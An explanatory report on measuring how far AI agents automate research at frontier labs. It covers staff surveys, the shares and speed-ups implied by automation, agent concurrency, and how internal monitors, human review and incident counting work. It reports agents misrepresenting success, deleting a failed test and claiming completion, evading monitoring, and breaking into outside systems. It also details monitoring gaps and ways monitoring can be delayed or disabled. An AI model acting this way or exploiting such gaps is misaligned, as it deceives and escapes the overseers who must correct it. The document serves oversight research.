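Surveys can cover work that leaves no code behind, such as choosing an experiment or interpreting a strange result. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that the model raised their output about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the company's figures and called for better internal measurements, which it described as hard but doable.

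People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are much more capable, so the slowdown result is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

METR drew on that experience when it examined a different Anthropic survey. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied mainly on this survey of 16 staff, because the model had done too well on most of its autonomy tests for them to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

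METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer staff could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Staff who put the chance at 1% would therefore give the same answer as staff who put it at 45%, though 45% would be alarming. Staff could tell from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", wording that could have nudged staff towards low estimates. METR also thought the survey was weaker evidence because it had only 16 responses.

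Five of the 16 did not tick "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted each of them individually and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, although it had only summaries of the conversations. It was concerned that Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, and that people may give a more reassuring answer in conversation than on a form.

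Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped this objection and a minor one from an updated version of its review, but it kept its criticisms of the survey's design.

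METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It recommended that surveys include more people, word the questions neutrally, describe how long each respondent had used the model, and let respondents give any percentage or at least choose an option such as "below 1%". A survey with those changes would still measure opinion, but if it used the same wording each quarter, it could show whether the staff's view was changing even if their estimates were all too high.

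### How weights change the share

Suppose a company has 100 research tasks. Fifty take one hour each and fifty take nine hours each, and AI leads all the short ones and none of the long ones. AI's share of the research is then 50% by number of tasks but 10% by hours (50 out of 500). Both figures are correct, so a company that wanted to look more or less automated could choose between them.

Counting tasks can overstate AI's share of the work because AI tends to take over short, well-defined tasks first. The count also depends on how a company divides its work. If the company records one long project as a single item but an agent's repairs as thirty separate ones, a count by task will exaggerate the agent's part. Weighting by hours largely removes this problem, since thirty ten-minute repairs amount to five hours however the company groups them.

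Measuring AI's share in hours is also difficult because AI changes how long tasks take. Suppose AI finishes each of the fifty short tasks in six minutes. Those tasks then take five of the 455 hours spent in total, so AI's share is about 1%. By this measure, AI would seem to do less as it got faster. The company could avoid this by counting the hours a person would have needed without AI, but someone would have to estimate that time for every task, and the estimates will be unreliable for work that no person has ever done by hand.

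Hours also don't reflect importance. Deciding whether to start a very large training run may take one meeting and commit more money than a month of coding. There is no single correct weight for such a decision, but a company could publish AI's share of the work separately for each of Epoch AI's six categories, so that readers could see whether AI was leading decisions or only building and running things.

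All of these weights assume that the work itself stays the same. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff do 100 hours of research in a week without AI. The next week they do another 100 hours of the same kind of work, and agents add minor tests that would have taken a person 35 hours and that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now leads 35 of 135 hours, or 26%, even though staff still do all the kinds of work they did before.

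The share is still useful, although the objection is a good reason not to treat it as a measure of replacement. One solution is to borrow from price statistics, which measure inflation by tracking the cost of a fixed basket of goods. A company could track a fixed list of research tasks, weighted by the hours staff spent on them before agents arrived, and report newly invented work separately. It would have to revise the list occasionally as old tasks disappeared, and publish figures for both the old and new lists for at least one period so that readers could compare results across the change.

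### Why a share is not a speed

Even a perfectly weighted share would not show how fast research was moving. Suppose that AI leads a fraction p of the work, measured in the hours it took before AI, that AI makes this part s times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

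Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that remain slow take up more of the total time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported a textbook case at Anthropic, where faster coding had made human review the constraint.

If the AI-led part took no time, the term p/s would be zero. With a share of 26%, research would then move at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. With a share of 90%, it would move at most ten times as fast. Anthropic's figure of over 90% does not imply a speedup close to ten times, because most of that work is at AL3, which still needs a person's time throughout. If the 26% took no time, another 64% went 1.5 times as fast, and the last 10% stayed the same, research would move about 1.9 times as fast.

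Under the formula, the last few percentage points also matter most. Going from zero to 26% raises the limit to 1.35 times, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from ten times to a hundred. This supports METR's point about the February Risk Report that progress could accelerate massively without full automation if AI carried out all the experiments and analysis while people only set the direction. The share at AL5 might still be zero in that case.

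These limits assume that the AI share is measured in working time, rather than tasks or messages, and that AI adds no work for people. Either assumption may fail. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees had also begun to spend time monitoring agents and building tools to keep track of them. If the AI-led 26% took no time but supervising it took 10% of the original working time, the gain would fall from 1.35 to about 1.19 times.

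Research also involves waiting. If a project consists of four days of staff work followed by a six-day training run, removing 26% of the staff work saves about one day out of ten, so the project finishes only about 1.1 times as fast. Staff can work on something else during the six days, but there may not be enough compute for the extra projects.

On the other hand, progress could exceed the limit, because the formula assumes that the amount and quality of work stay the same. Agents can try ideas that nobody would have had time for, and one of those ideas might save months. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company noted that its compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not explain the whole increase. More experiments also do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

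Researchers disagree widely about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than it had observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was the fourfold increase that its staff reported. Redwood Research guessed that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. Until someone settles that question, nobody can convert the share of work that is automated into a rate of progress with much confidence. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not contradict the company's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because that statement compared the company's pace with what it would have been without AI, and its staff were already using AI a year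 earlier.

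## How many AI agents run at once

The same automation share, meaning the share of research that AI leads, could come from a few hundred agents or from tens of thousands. Concurrency, the number of agents running at once, matters mainly for safety because it affects how much work people would have to supervise and how far one fault could spread before anyone noticed.

Engineers at Anthropic used Claude to speed up the company's chat website and desktop app in a two-week project in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). At one point, more than 150 threads of work were running at once. People approved all of the more than 3,000 changes, or about 300 per working day. At five minutes each, checking them would take three people working full time. The team said that none of the changes caused an incident for customers, but speed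 is easy to measure, and an automatic check rejected changes that slowed the software down again. Reviewers face harder judgements when agents choose training data or interpret results.

People may also get worse at checking as the volume grows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that putting a person in charge does not make oversight reliable, and that extended use of AI erodes the thinking skills oversight depends on. It is a position paper that draws on automation research in several fields, so it gives reason for concern but does not measure what happens at AI companies. Anthropic's staff increasingly use agents to manage other agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

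Faults can spread because agents often share a model, instructions or data. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while working from a shared database. An error in such a database could mislead every agent that reads it. Software can check each step of a formal proof, but most research findings have no equivalent test. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly 12,000 agents coordinated faster than people could follow, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside investigators, said there was too much data to understand the events without help from AI.

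Running more agents also increases the number that misbehave, even if faults are rare. If one agent in 10,000 misbehaves, a company running 30,000 should expect about three to be misbehaving at any moment. How much damage they could do depends on their access, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues gave deployment counts a low priority.

### The published figures

Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. That figure covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so the total was probably higher.

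OpenAI published a ratio of agent running time to human working time instead of a count of agents. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled in about two and a half months.

OpenAI also reported that more of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. Running that many seems to have been unusual outside the frontier companies. In *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, jellyfishresearch examined a month of usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time and only 4.7% reached four. The comparison exaggerates the difference because OpenAI counted subagents (helpers that an agent starts for itself), which the Claude Code records did not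 show.

OpenAI's last figure is spending on tokens. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices it charges outside developers, so they are not what the work cost the company. Willison (2026) thought the chart of the median researcher's use best illustrated the rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI that year. The median is useful because a few very heavy users have little effect on it.

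The two spending figures differ by a factor of almost twelve, which shows how unevenly researchers use agents. An average does not show this. Suppose one researcher in a group of ten runs 200 agent-hours a day and the other nine run five each. The average is about 25, close to OpenAI's ratio, but nobody in the group runs close to that many, and one person does most of the supervision.

Spending is a poor substitute for a count because prices change over time and differ between models, but it allows a rough estimate. In an April 2026 safety experiment that Anthropic described, agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, $600 would buy about 27 agent-hours and $7,000 about 310, equivalent to 13 agents running for 24 hours. The experiment used another company's model, so the numbers at OpenAI could be very different.

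### Converting the units

At eight hours to a workday, OpenAI's ratio works out as

3.1 agent-workdays × 8 hours = 24.8 agent-hours per human workday

This is roughly one agent running round the clock for each day a person works. It could equally be three agents running through office hours, or 25 running for an hour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the ratio doesn't mean one AI did three days' worth of research in a day, because it adds up the running time of many agents and doesn't measure their output.

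Counting weekends lowers the average. Five working days at 24.8 agent-hours each come to 124 agent-hours, and a week has 168 hours. If those 124 agent-hours include everything that ran on Saturday and Sunday, each full-time researcher had an average of about three-quarters of an agent running over the week.

Anthropic's count converts the other way. If 30,000 was a steady average through the day and night, then

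30,000 agents × 24 hours ÷ 8 = 90,000 agent-workdays per day

Comparing that number with OpenAI's 3.1 requires knowing how many people were working with those agents. The ratio would be 30 to 1 if 3,000 people were at work that day, and 10 to 1 if 9,000 were.

Anthropic has also published ratios of agent hours to employee hours, but the missing headcount cannot be reliably calculated from them. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Dividing 90,000 by 19 would suggest about 4,700 people, but the ratio covers only agents that employees direct themselves, while the count of 30,000 may include agents that nobody directs. The count also covers only one platform and includes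 engineering as well as research.

Anthropic's researchers may well use more agent-hours than OpenAI's, but the figures of 19 and 3.1 are not enough to conclude that they use six times as many. The size of the difference depends on choices that the two companies made separately.

### What a common definition must fix

Companies would have to agree on at least five points before readers could compare their figures:

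- Peak or average. A company that runs 50,000 agents for eight hours and 20,000 for the other sixteen has an average of 30,000 and a peak of 50,000. OpenAI's count of researchers with four or more agents uses each person's highest number that day, so someone who ran four for a minute counts the same as someone who ran four all day.
- Subagents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, notes that agents hand dozens of tasks on to subagents. A researcher who starts one agent, which then starts 30 more, is running either one agent or 31.
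- Idle agents. An agent that has stopped to ask a question may stay open for hours. The definition must state whether it still counts as running.
- Platforms. Anthropic's count covers a single platform, and OpenAI's figures cover most of its agent use but not all. If staff moved to a tool outside the count, concurrency would seem to fall although nothing had changed.
- Staff. OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Leaving out people who seldom use agents would raise the ratio, as the difference between Anthropic's 6 to 1 and 19 to 1 suggests.

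Idle time could change the figures most. Business Today reported that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If 80% of the 30,000 agents were waiting, only about 6,000 would be working at any moment. Similarly, if the ratio of 19 to 1 included waiting time, excluding it would lower the ratio to 3.8 to 1, not far above OpenAI's. These calculations are illustrative, since the 80% may not apply to either figure.

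The 80% figure is uncertain. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (2026), it is the share of session delays caused by waiting for people, and that waiting could be a much smaller share of the whole session. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, also cautions that a measure based on clock time counts an employee who goes home for the night as a bottleneck.

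A dashboard should probably count agents that are waiting for approval separately from those that are working. A waiting agent can do little harm, but it needs somebody's attention, and a long queue would show that staff cannot keep up. For each group, a company could report the average and peak number of agents and how many were subagents. It would also need to publish the hours those staff worked over the same period, so that readers could calculate the ratio of agents to staff hours.

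The definition must then stay the same from one report to the next. Anthropic counted both interactive and autonomous agents when it announced that agent hours had overtaken human hours in March 2026, but its August ratio of 6 to 1 covers only interactive agents. A reader who compared the two would probably underestimate the growth.

### Hours, actions and unsupervised runs

Agent-hours are easier to compare than a count of agents, because they add up over a day or a month and a brief peak barely affects them. They measure how much work agents do in total, but not how much could go wrong before somebody reacts. Ten agents running for 24 hours and 240 agents running for one hour both use 240 agent-hours. If every agent starts with the same faulty instruction and a person notices after an hour, the ten agents will have done ten hours of faulty work and the 240 agents will have done 240.

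The number of agents running at once also indicates how many could interact. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express, in *When AI agents slip the leash*, that current monitoring is likely to miss coordination that is visible only in the group as a whole. A thousand agents working as one team have far more opportunity to coordinate than a thousand on unrelated tasks, so it would be useful to report the size of the largest team as well as the total.

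A count of actions comes closer to the number of chances for something to go wrong. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to KSL.com's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. If the same 30,000 agents made those decisions and ran all month, each made about one every 80 seconds. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take about 16,500 people working full time, so automated monitoring has to do most of the checking. But a count of actions gives the same weight to opening a file and deleting a database, and a company could halve it by combining every two steps into one.

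The length of unsupervised runs shows how far an agent can get before a person looks at its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. The typical run lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. At the 99.9th percentile, runs had lengthened from under 25 minutes to over 45. That February study covered all kinds of users, and agents have become much more capable since. A dashboard that gave only the median would miss the longest runs, which matter most for risk. Length can also mislead, because an agent may spend hours watching a training run and do almost nothing.

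Long runs and high concurrency can occur together. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* found that by June 2026 the top 1% of the company's users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours in a day, spread over several agents. That requires at least three agents running at once, or at least four if none run during the user's eight hours of sleep.

Concurrency is most informative in combination with the rate of actions and the delay before review:

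actions awaiting review ≈ agents running × actions per agent per hour × hours until review

With 30,000 agents each taking 45 actions an hour, a one-hour review delay would leave about 1.35 million actions unreviewed at any moment, and a five-minute delay would leave about 112,000. Anthropic's automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect, so the company's backlog would consist of actions awaiting slower checks, including any human review.

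## How agents' work is monitored and reviewed

Suppose an agent at Anthropic is clearing space on a shared disk and decides to delete a folder of old test results. The command goes first to the company's online monitor, which can block it before it runs. If the monitor allows the command, the deletion is recorded in the transcript, along with everything else the agent read, wrote and did. An offline monitor analyses the transcript afterwards and may flag it for a second automated review. The most serious cases go to a person, who investigates what happened and decides whether the company should treat it as an incident.

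Of Anthropic's three oversight variables, coverage describes how much activity enters this process at all. The other two differ from step to step: the online check, the offline analysis and the human reading each have their own review latency, and each monitor has its own escalation rate, whether it blocks actions or passes cases on. Mint and Business Today reported Anthropic's figures for August 2026:

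| Step | Figure | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitor: coverage | 100% | Agents' actions on the most-used internal platform |
| Online monitor: latency | Usually seconds | The same actions |
| Online monitor: blocked | About one in 47,000 (0.002%) | More than 1 billion decisions by research and engineering agents |
| Offline monitor: flagged | One to two per 1,000, or about 100,000 a week | Transcripts |
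| Human review | About 50 cases a week | The highest-priority cases from the offline monitor |

The block rate can't be compared directly with the much higher flag rate, because the first is per decision and the second is per transcript, and a transcript can contain many decisions. The two rates may also cover different work. If 100,000 transcripts are one or two in every thousand, the offline monitor analyses between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week. The research and engineering agents made roughly 226 million decisions a week, which would leave between two and five decisions per transcript, very few for agents that can work for hours. The offline monitor may also cover other internal uses of Claude, or Anthropic may split a long session into many transcripts. Readers cannot combine a company's rates until it explains what each rate covers and how it counts transcripts.

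If each case is a single transcript, people see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the offline monitor flags. Fifty may be the number of cases the reviewers have time for, in which case the figure would stay near 50 even if misbehaviour doubled.

### What coverage leaves out

Anthropic's figure of 100% applies to one platform. Coverage elsewhere was lower, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares what the three companies had disclosed by the end of October. In its August risk report, with data up to mid-July, Anthropic said that most high-risk internal use took place on monitored systems, but it gave no percentages. It reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some other traffic. That traffic included cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

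A sample of 0.2% is one transcript in 500. If an incident left traces in ten transcripts, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them. The incident would have to leave traces in nearly 350 transcripts for that chance to reach 50%. Sampling at this rate can show how often a common fault occurs, but it will usually miss a rare and serious one.

An overall percentage can hide a gap in monitoring. Suppose agents take 10 million actions on a fully monitored platform and another 100,000 on a system that controls training, where the company samples 0.2% of actions. Overall coverage is 99%, although the company reviews very few actions on the system where a mistake could do the most damage. A company should therefore report coverage separately for the kinds of access that matter most, such as access to training code or the internet.

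A company's actual monitoring coverage can also differ from what it planned. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found that about 10% of the traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since corrected most of the faults they found. To find such a gap, a company has to compare the monitor's records with a separate record of agent activity, such as the log of requests to the model, because the monitor's records don't include activity it never received.

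Coverage also doesn't measure how good the monitoring is, since a monitor that approved everything would still have 100% coverage. Companies count very different systems as monitoring. Diario TI describes four layers at OpenAI: probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reads the conversation and the agent's written reasoning, an investigating agent that reconstructs suspicious cases, and, for sensitive work, a comparison with network records. Anthropic's offline monitors are weaker than the models they monitor. All three companies rely on reading their models' written reasoning, which they consider a fragile source of evidence.

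### How long review takes

Anthropic's August figures give the online monitor's latency as "usually within seconds". Because that check comes before the action, its latency is mainly the time the agent has to wait. Offline review comes after the action, so any damage can continue until somebody responds. A company should therefore report the two latencies separately. It should also report the slowest cases, because "usually" could leave out a great many checks. If one decision in a thousand were slow, that would be a million slow checks in August.

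Human review takes much longer than a few seconds, and Diario TI describes Anthropic's as slow. At OpenAI, alerts from outside frontier training reached the people responsible only during working hours, and the company had turned off such alerts for internal Codex traffic. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. In that time, an agent acting about 45 times an hour, the average rate estimated above for Anthropic's agents, would take about 2,800 more actions.

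OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors and found that they would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is ample time if someone is on duty, but if the alert had to wait until the end of a weekend, the break-in could be over before anyone read it. A useful latency figure would therefore measure the time from the agent's action until a person or an automatic control could stop the agent, rather than until the monitor raised an alert.

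Average review latency can be misleading because it leaves out actions that are never reviewed. METR and Redwood Research found that an agent could, in some circumstances, delay OpenAI's monitoring indefinitely. If a monitor reviews 90 of 100 actions within a minute and never reaches the other ten, the average latency of completed reviews is under a minute, and skipping the slowest cases would lower it further. Publishing the share of actions still unreviewed after a day would reveal the problem.

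### What a low escalation rate can mean

Anthropic's interpretation of its figures, according to Infobae, is that individual agents rarely misbehave, although the consequences of a single decision could grow as automation increases. One block in 47,000 decisions is consistent with that. It is equally consistent with a monitor that misses most misbehaviour. The difference depends on the detection rate, the share of real misbehaviour that monitoring catches, and on how many of the blocks were correct:

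real cases = blocks × share of blocks that were correct ÷ detection rate

At one block in every 47,000 decisions, a billion decisions produce about 21,300 blocks. The August figures don't include the share of blocks that were correct or the share of real cases the monitor detected, so the values used here for both are hypothetical. Suppose half the blocks were correct, and the monitor therefore stopped about 10,600 real cases. If it detected 90% of real cases, there were about 11,800 in total and about 1,200 got through. If it detected 30%, there were about 35,500 in total and nearly 25,000 got through. Anthropic would have published the same block rate either way.

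The share of correct blocks matters just as much. If only a tenth were correct, the two totals would fall to about 2,400 and 7,100. A company could estimate this share fairly easily by having people review a random sample of blocked actions. Even then, the total would count actions rather than separate episodes, since an agent that tries a forbidden command 50 times may produce 50 blocks.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose that by the next report the rate has fallen by a third, to one block in 70,500 decisions. The agents may be misbehaving a third less often, or they may be misbehaving as often as before while the detection rate has dropped from 90% to 60%, perhaps because newer models are better at making harmful actions look routine. The company may also have made the monitor less sensitive because too many false alarms were interrupting people's work. A dashboard would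 need to list every change to the monitor, and ideally the company would run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

A monitor that blocks dangerous actions will still miss many kinds of bad work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and a similar share contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete.

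Those rates are per session. If a session at Anthropic contained 100 decisions, one block in 47,000 decisions would affect at most about 0.2% of sessions, a tenth of either of Zhang's rates. The comparison is loose because the sessions Zhang studied came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work, with different users and tasks. An online monitor also wouldn't normally stop a false report of success, which could mislead a researcher about an experiment. A low block rate is therefore poor evidence that agents' work can be trusted.

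Each additional step before human review can lose more cases. If, hypothetically, an offline monitor flags 80% of serious cases and a second automated review forwards half of those, human reviewers will see at most 40% of serious cases. A company should therefore measure the detection rate for the whole review process as well as for each monitor.

### Finding the missing detection rate

Reviewers can look for cases that monitors missed by reading unflagged transcripts. This works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. If reviewers read 3,000 of these transcripts chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contains misbehaviour. At 50 million transcripts a week, up to about 50,000 could still contain misbehaviour each week.

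Companies can get a better estimate by running staged sabotage tests of the kind Chan and colleagues propose and reporting the detection rate both overall and by type of task. The overall rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a company stages 150 crude sabotage attempts and 50 subtle ones, and its monitors catch all the crude attempts but only 30 of the subtle ones. The overall detection rate is 90%, but the rate for subtle attempts is 60%. The company could raise the overall rate simply by adding more crude attempts.

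Staged tests also take place in a protected copy of the company's systems, to avoid damaging the real ones, and the model may behave differently there. Models told to misbehave may also do so differently from models that misbehave unprompted. Charnock and colleagues would ask companies whether they had tried, through instructions or extra training, to make a model fool the monitors consistently. This is a tougher test than a fixed list of bad actions, but the result will depend on how hard the testers tried.

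Outside evaluators could make the tests less dependent on the company's own choices. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, have become the main oversight of internal agents. They propose that evaluators working inside a company test six claims about its monitoring. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use, would detect agents operating outside the company's control, and can themselves be trusted. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal deliberately excludes blocking and other containment, so it would test only whether someone notices misbehaviour.

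Outside tests have led to fixes at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, according to Diario TI, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the safeguards. It also pointed to areas of reduced coverage and simple ways to disable the monitoring. Companies have a reason to withhold details of such weaknesses, since they could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. Publishing an overall detection rate would reveal much less. However, Chan and colleagues warn that only companies with strong results might publish them.

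Companies can also test their monitoring by replaying known failures. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident covers a single case, and success was likely because the company had expanded its monitoring in response to that incident. Anthropic ran a larger exercise on ordinary bugs, using an automated reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they join the codebase. *When AI builds itself* reports that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website if it had checked every past change. It would probably catch a larger share of bugs in general, because the company's engineers had already missed all of these, but it may catch a smaller share of deliberate sabotage, which a model would try to hide.

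### What people read

Human review needs its own measures. One of Charnock and colleagues' priorities is the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. Neither Anthropic's three oversight variables nor OpenAI's September snapshot includes it.

The percentage of changes that people read doesn't show whether they read the important ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 changes to a pipeline in a month. Of these, 950 are minor and 50 alter the training data or how the system scores a model's answers. If experts read 600 of the minor changes and none of the 50, the company can report 60%. If they read only the 50, it must report 5%, although it has probably made much better use of their time. A separate figure for the most consequential changes would avoid rewarding the first approach.

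Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a review. Chan and colleagues note that the term could mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit. An expert who approves a summary written by an agent has done less than one who reads the code, runs it and checks the result against the data. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing limited human oversight could attract criticism or attention from regulators, which gives companies a motive to use a loose definition.

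Time spent reviewing is one check on such generosity. The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose, which might use AI to categorise what is on researchers' screens, would separate time spent reviewing AI's work from time spent instructing AI and time spent correcting its behaviour. Companies would publish both the median and the mean, and both are useful. If one researcher in a team of ten does all the reviewing, for 30 hours a week, the mean is three hours and the median is zero, and the team's oversight depends entirely on that researcher.

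Employees may object to this kind of tracking. The software also cannot record thinking away from the screen or how closely someone is paying attention. Review time also changes for unrelated reasons, such as a new company priority.

### When review gets faster

Suppose a reviewer used to check 40 changes a week at half an hour each and now checks 120 at ten minutes each. The total is still 20 hours a week, but each change gets a third of the time. The reviewer may need less time because an automated reviewer removes simple errors first and points out the lines that matter, or may be skimming because the queue has tripled, and time records would look the same in both cases.

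Defects found later can help tell the two apart. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-produced code changes, analyses of experiments, and logs of how training runs were monitored. For each item, companies would record what kind of human review it received, how much AI assisted the reviewer, and any defects, including how serious they were and whether they were found during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. Companies would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

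The stage of discovery matters because better models can conceal worse review. Take 100 changes in each of two periods, with invented numbers:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Defects found during review | 8 | 2 |
| Defects found afterwards | 2 | 2 |
| Share caught by review | 80% | 50% |

Reviewers now catch a smaller share of the agents' errors, but the agents also make fewer errors, so the number of defects that escape review has not changed. That unchanged number makes the faster process look just as safe. If better tools explained the shorter review time, the share caught should have stayed near 80% or risen.

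This calculation includes only defects that have been found. People have also had more time to find defects in older work, so a company should compare periods by counting the defects found within the same interval after each one, such as 90 days. Some errors, particularly in conclusions drawn from experiments, could take much longer to find. Existing checks may also be better at catching human mistakes than AI mistakes.

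Comparisons between levels of review can mislead. A company will probably send its riskiest changes for a full audit, and careful auditors find more defects. Audited work may therefore seem worse than work that was reviewed only briefly. To measure the effect of review, the company could take a group of similar changes and choose some at random for extra scrutiny.

Attributing a defect to AI can also be difficult, since people and agents often write parts of the same work. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code proposed by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Defects are easier to identify in code than in scientific analyses, because code often fails visibly. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an analysis contains a defect, which makes comparisons between companies harder.

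*When AI builds itself* reports that the rate at which Anthropic staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude during a task fell steadily for a year, which raises the same question as faster review. The company presents this as evidence of better work, and cites Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, which rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged those sessions, and it counted a session as successful only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections, so the rate could have risen just because staff became less attentive and corrected less. Claude almost certainly improved a great deal over those months. To find out how much of the fall in corrections came from better work, Anthropic could have experts recheck a random sample of uncorrected sessions every quarter, always spending the same time on each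 session.

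## Which incidents are reported, and how

When a company finds that an agent has broken its instructions, it has to decide whether to count the case as an incident and whom to tell. Companies use different thresholds for what counts, and several cases in 2026 became public only after outsiders found them.

### Harm, attempts and broken limits

The narrowest definition requires harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of news about AI that separates incidents, in which AI did harm, from hazards, in which it could have. The monitor classed OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident because users had lost data. Harm is fairly easy to recognise, but a monitor that works from news reports will miss most of what happens inside companies.

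A wider definition adds attempts that a safeguard stopped, such as a blocked command to delete a database. The widest includes every breach of authorised limits. For example, an agent that opens a forbidden website and finds nothing useful causes no harm and isn't stopped by a safeguard, but its access shows that the limit doesn't work.

The choice of which incidents to report can change the count enormously. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Mowshowitz recounts the findings in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. A miscommunication had left the test environment open to the internet 141,006 times. In three of those cases, Claude broke into the systems of real companies. In one, it realised the target was real and stopped. In the other two, it carried on, and a harmful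 software package it had uploaded was downloaded 15 times.

Anthropic could have defended any of four incident totals. It could have counted all 141,006 tests with unintended internet access, though that figure mostly measures a mistake by the people who set up the tests. It could have counted the three break-ins, or only the two that the model did not abandon. It could also have counted only the break-ins that a safeguard stopped, which would have given a total of zero because nobody noticed the break-ins at the time.

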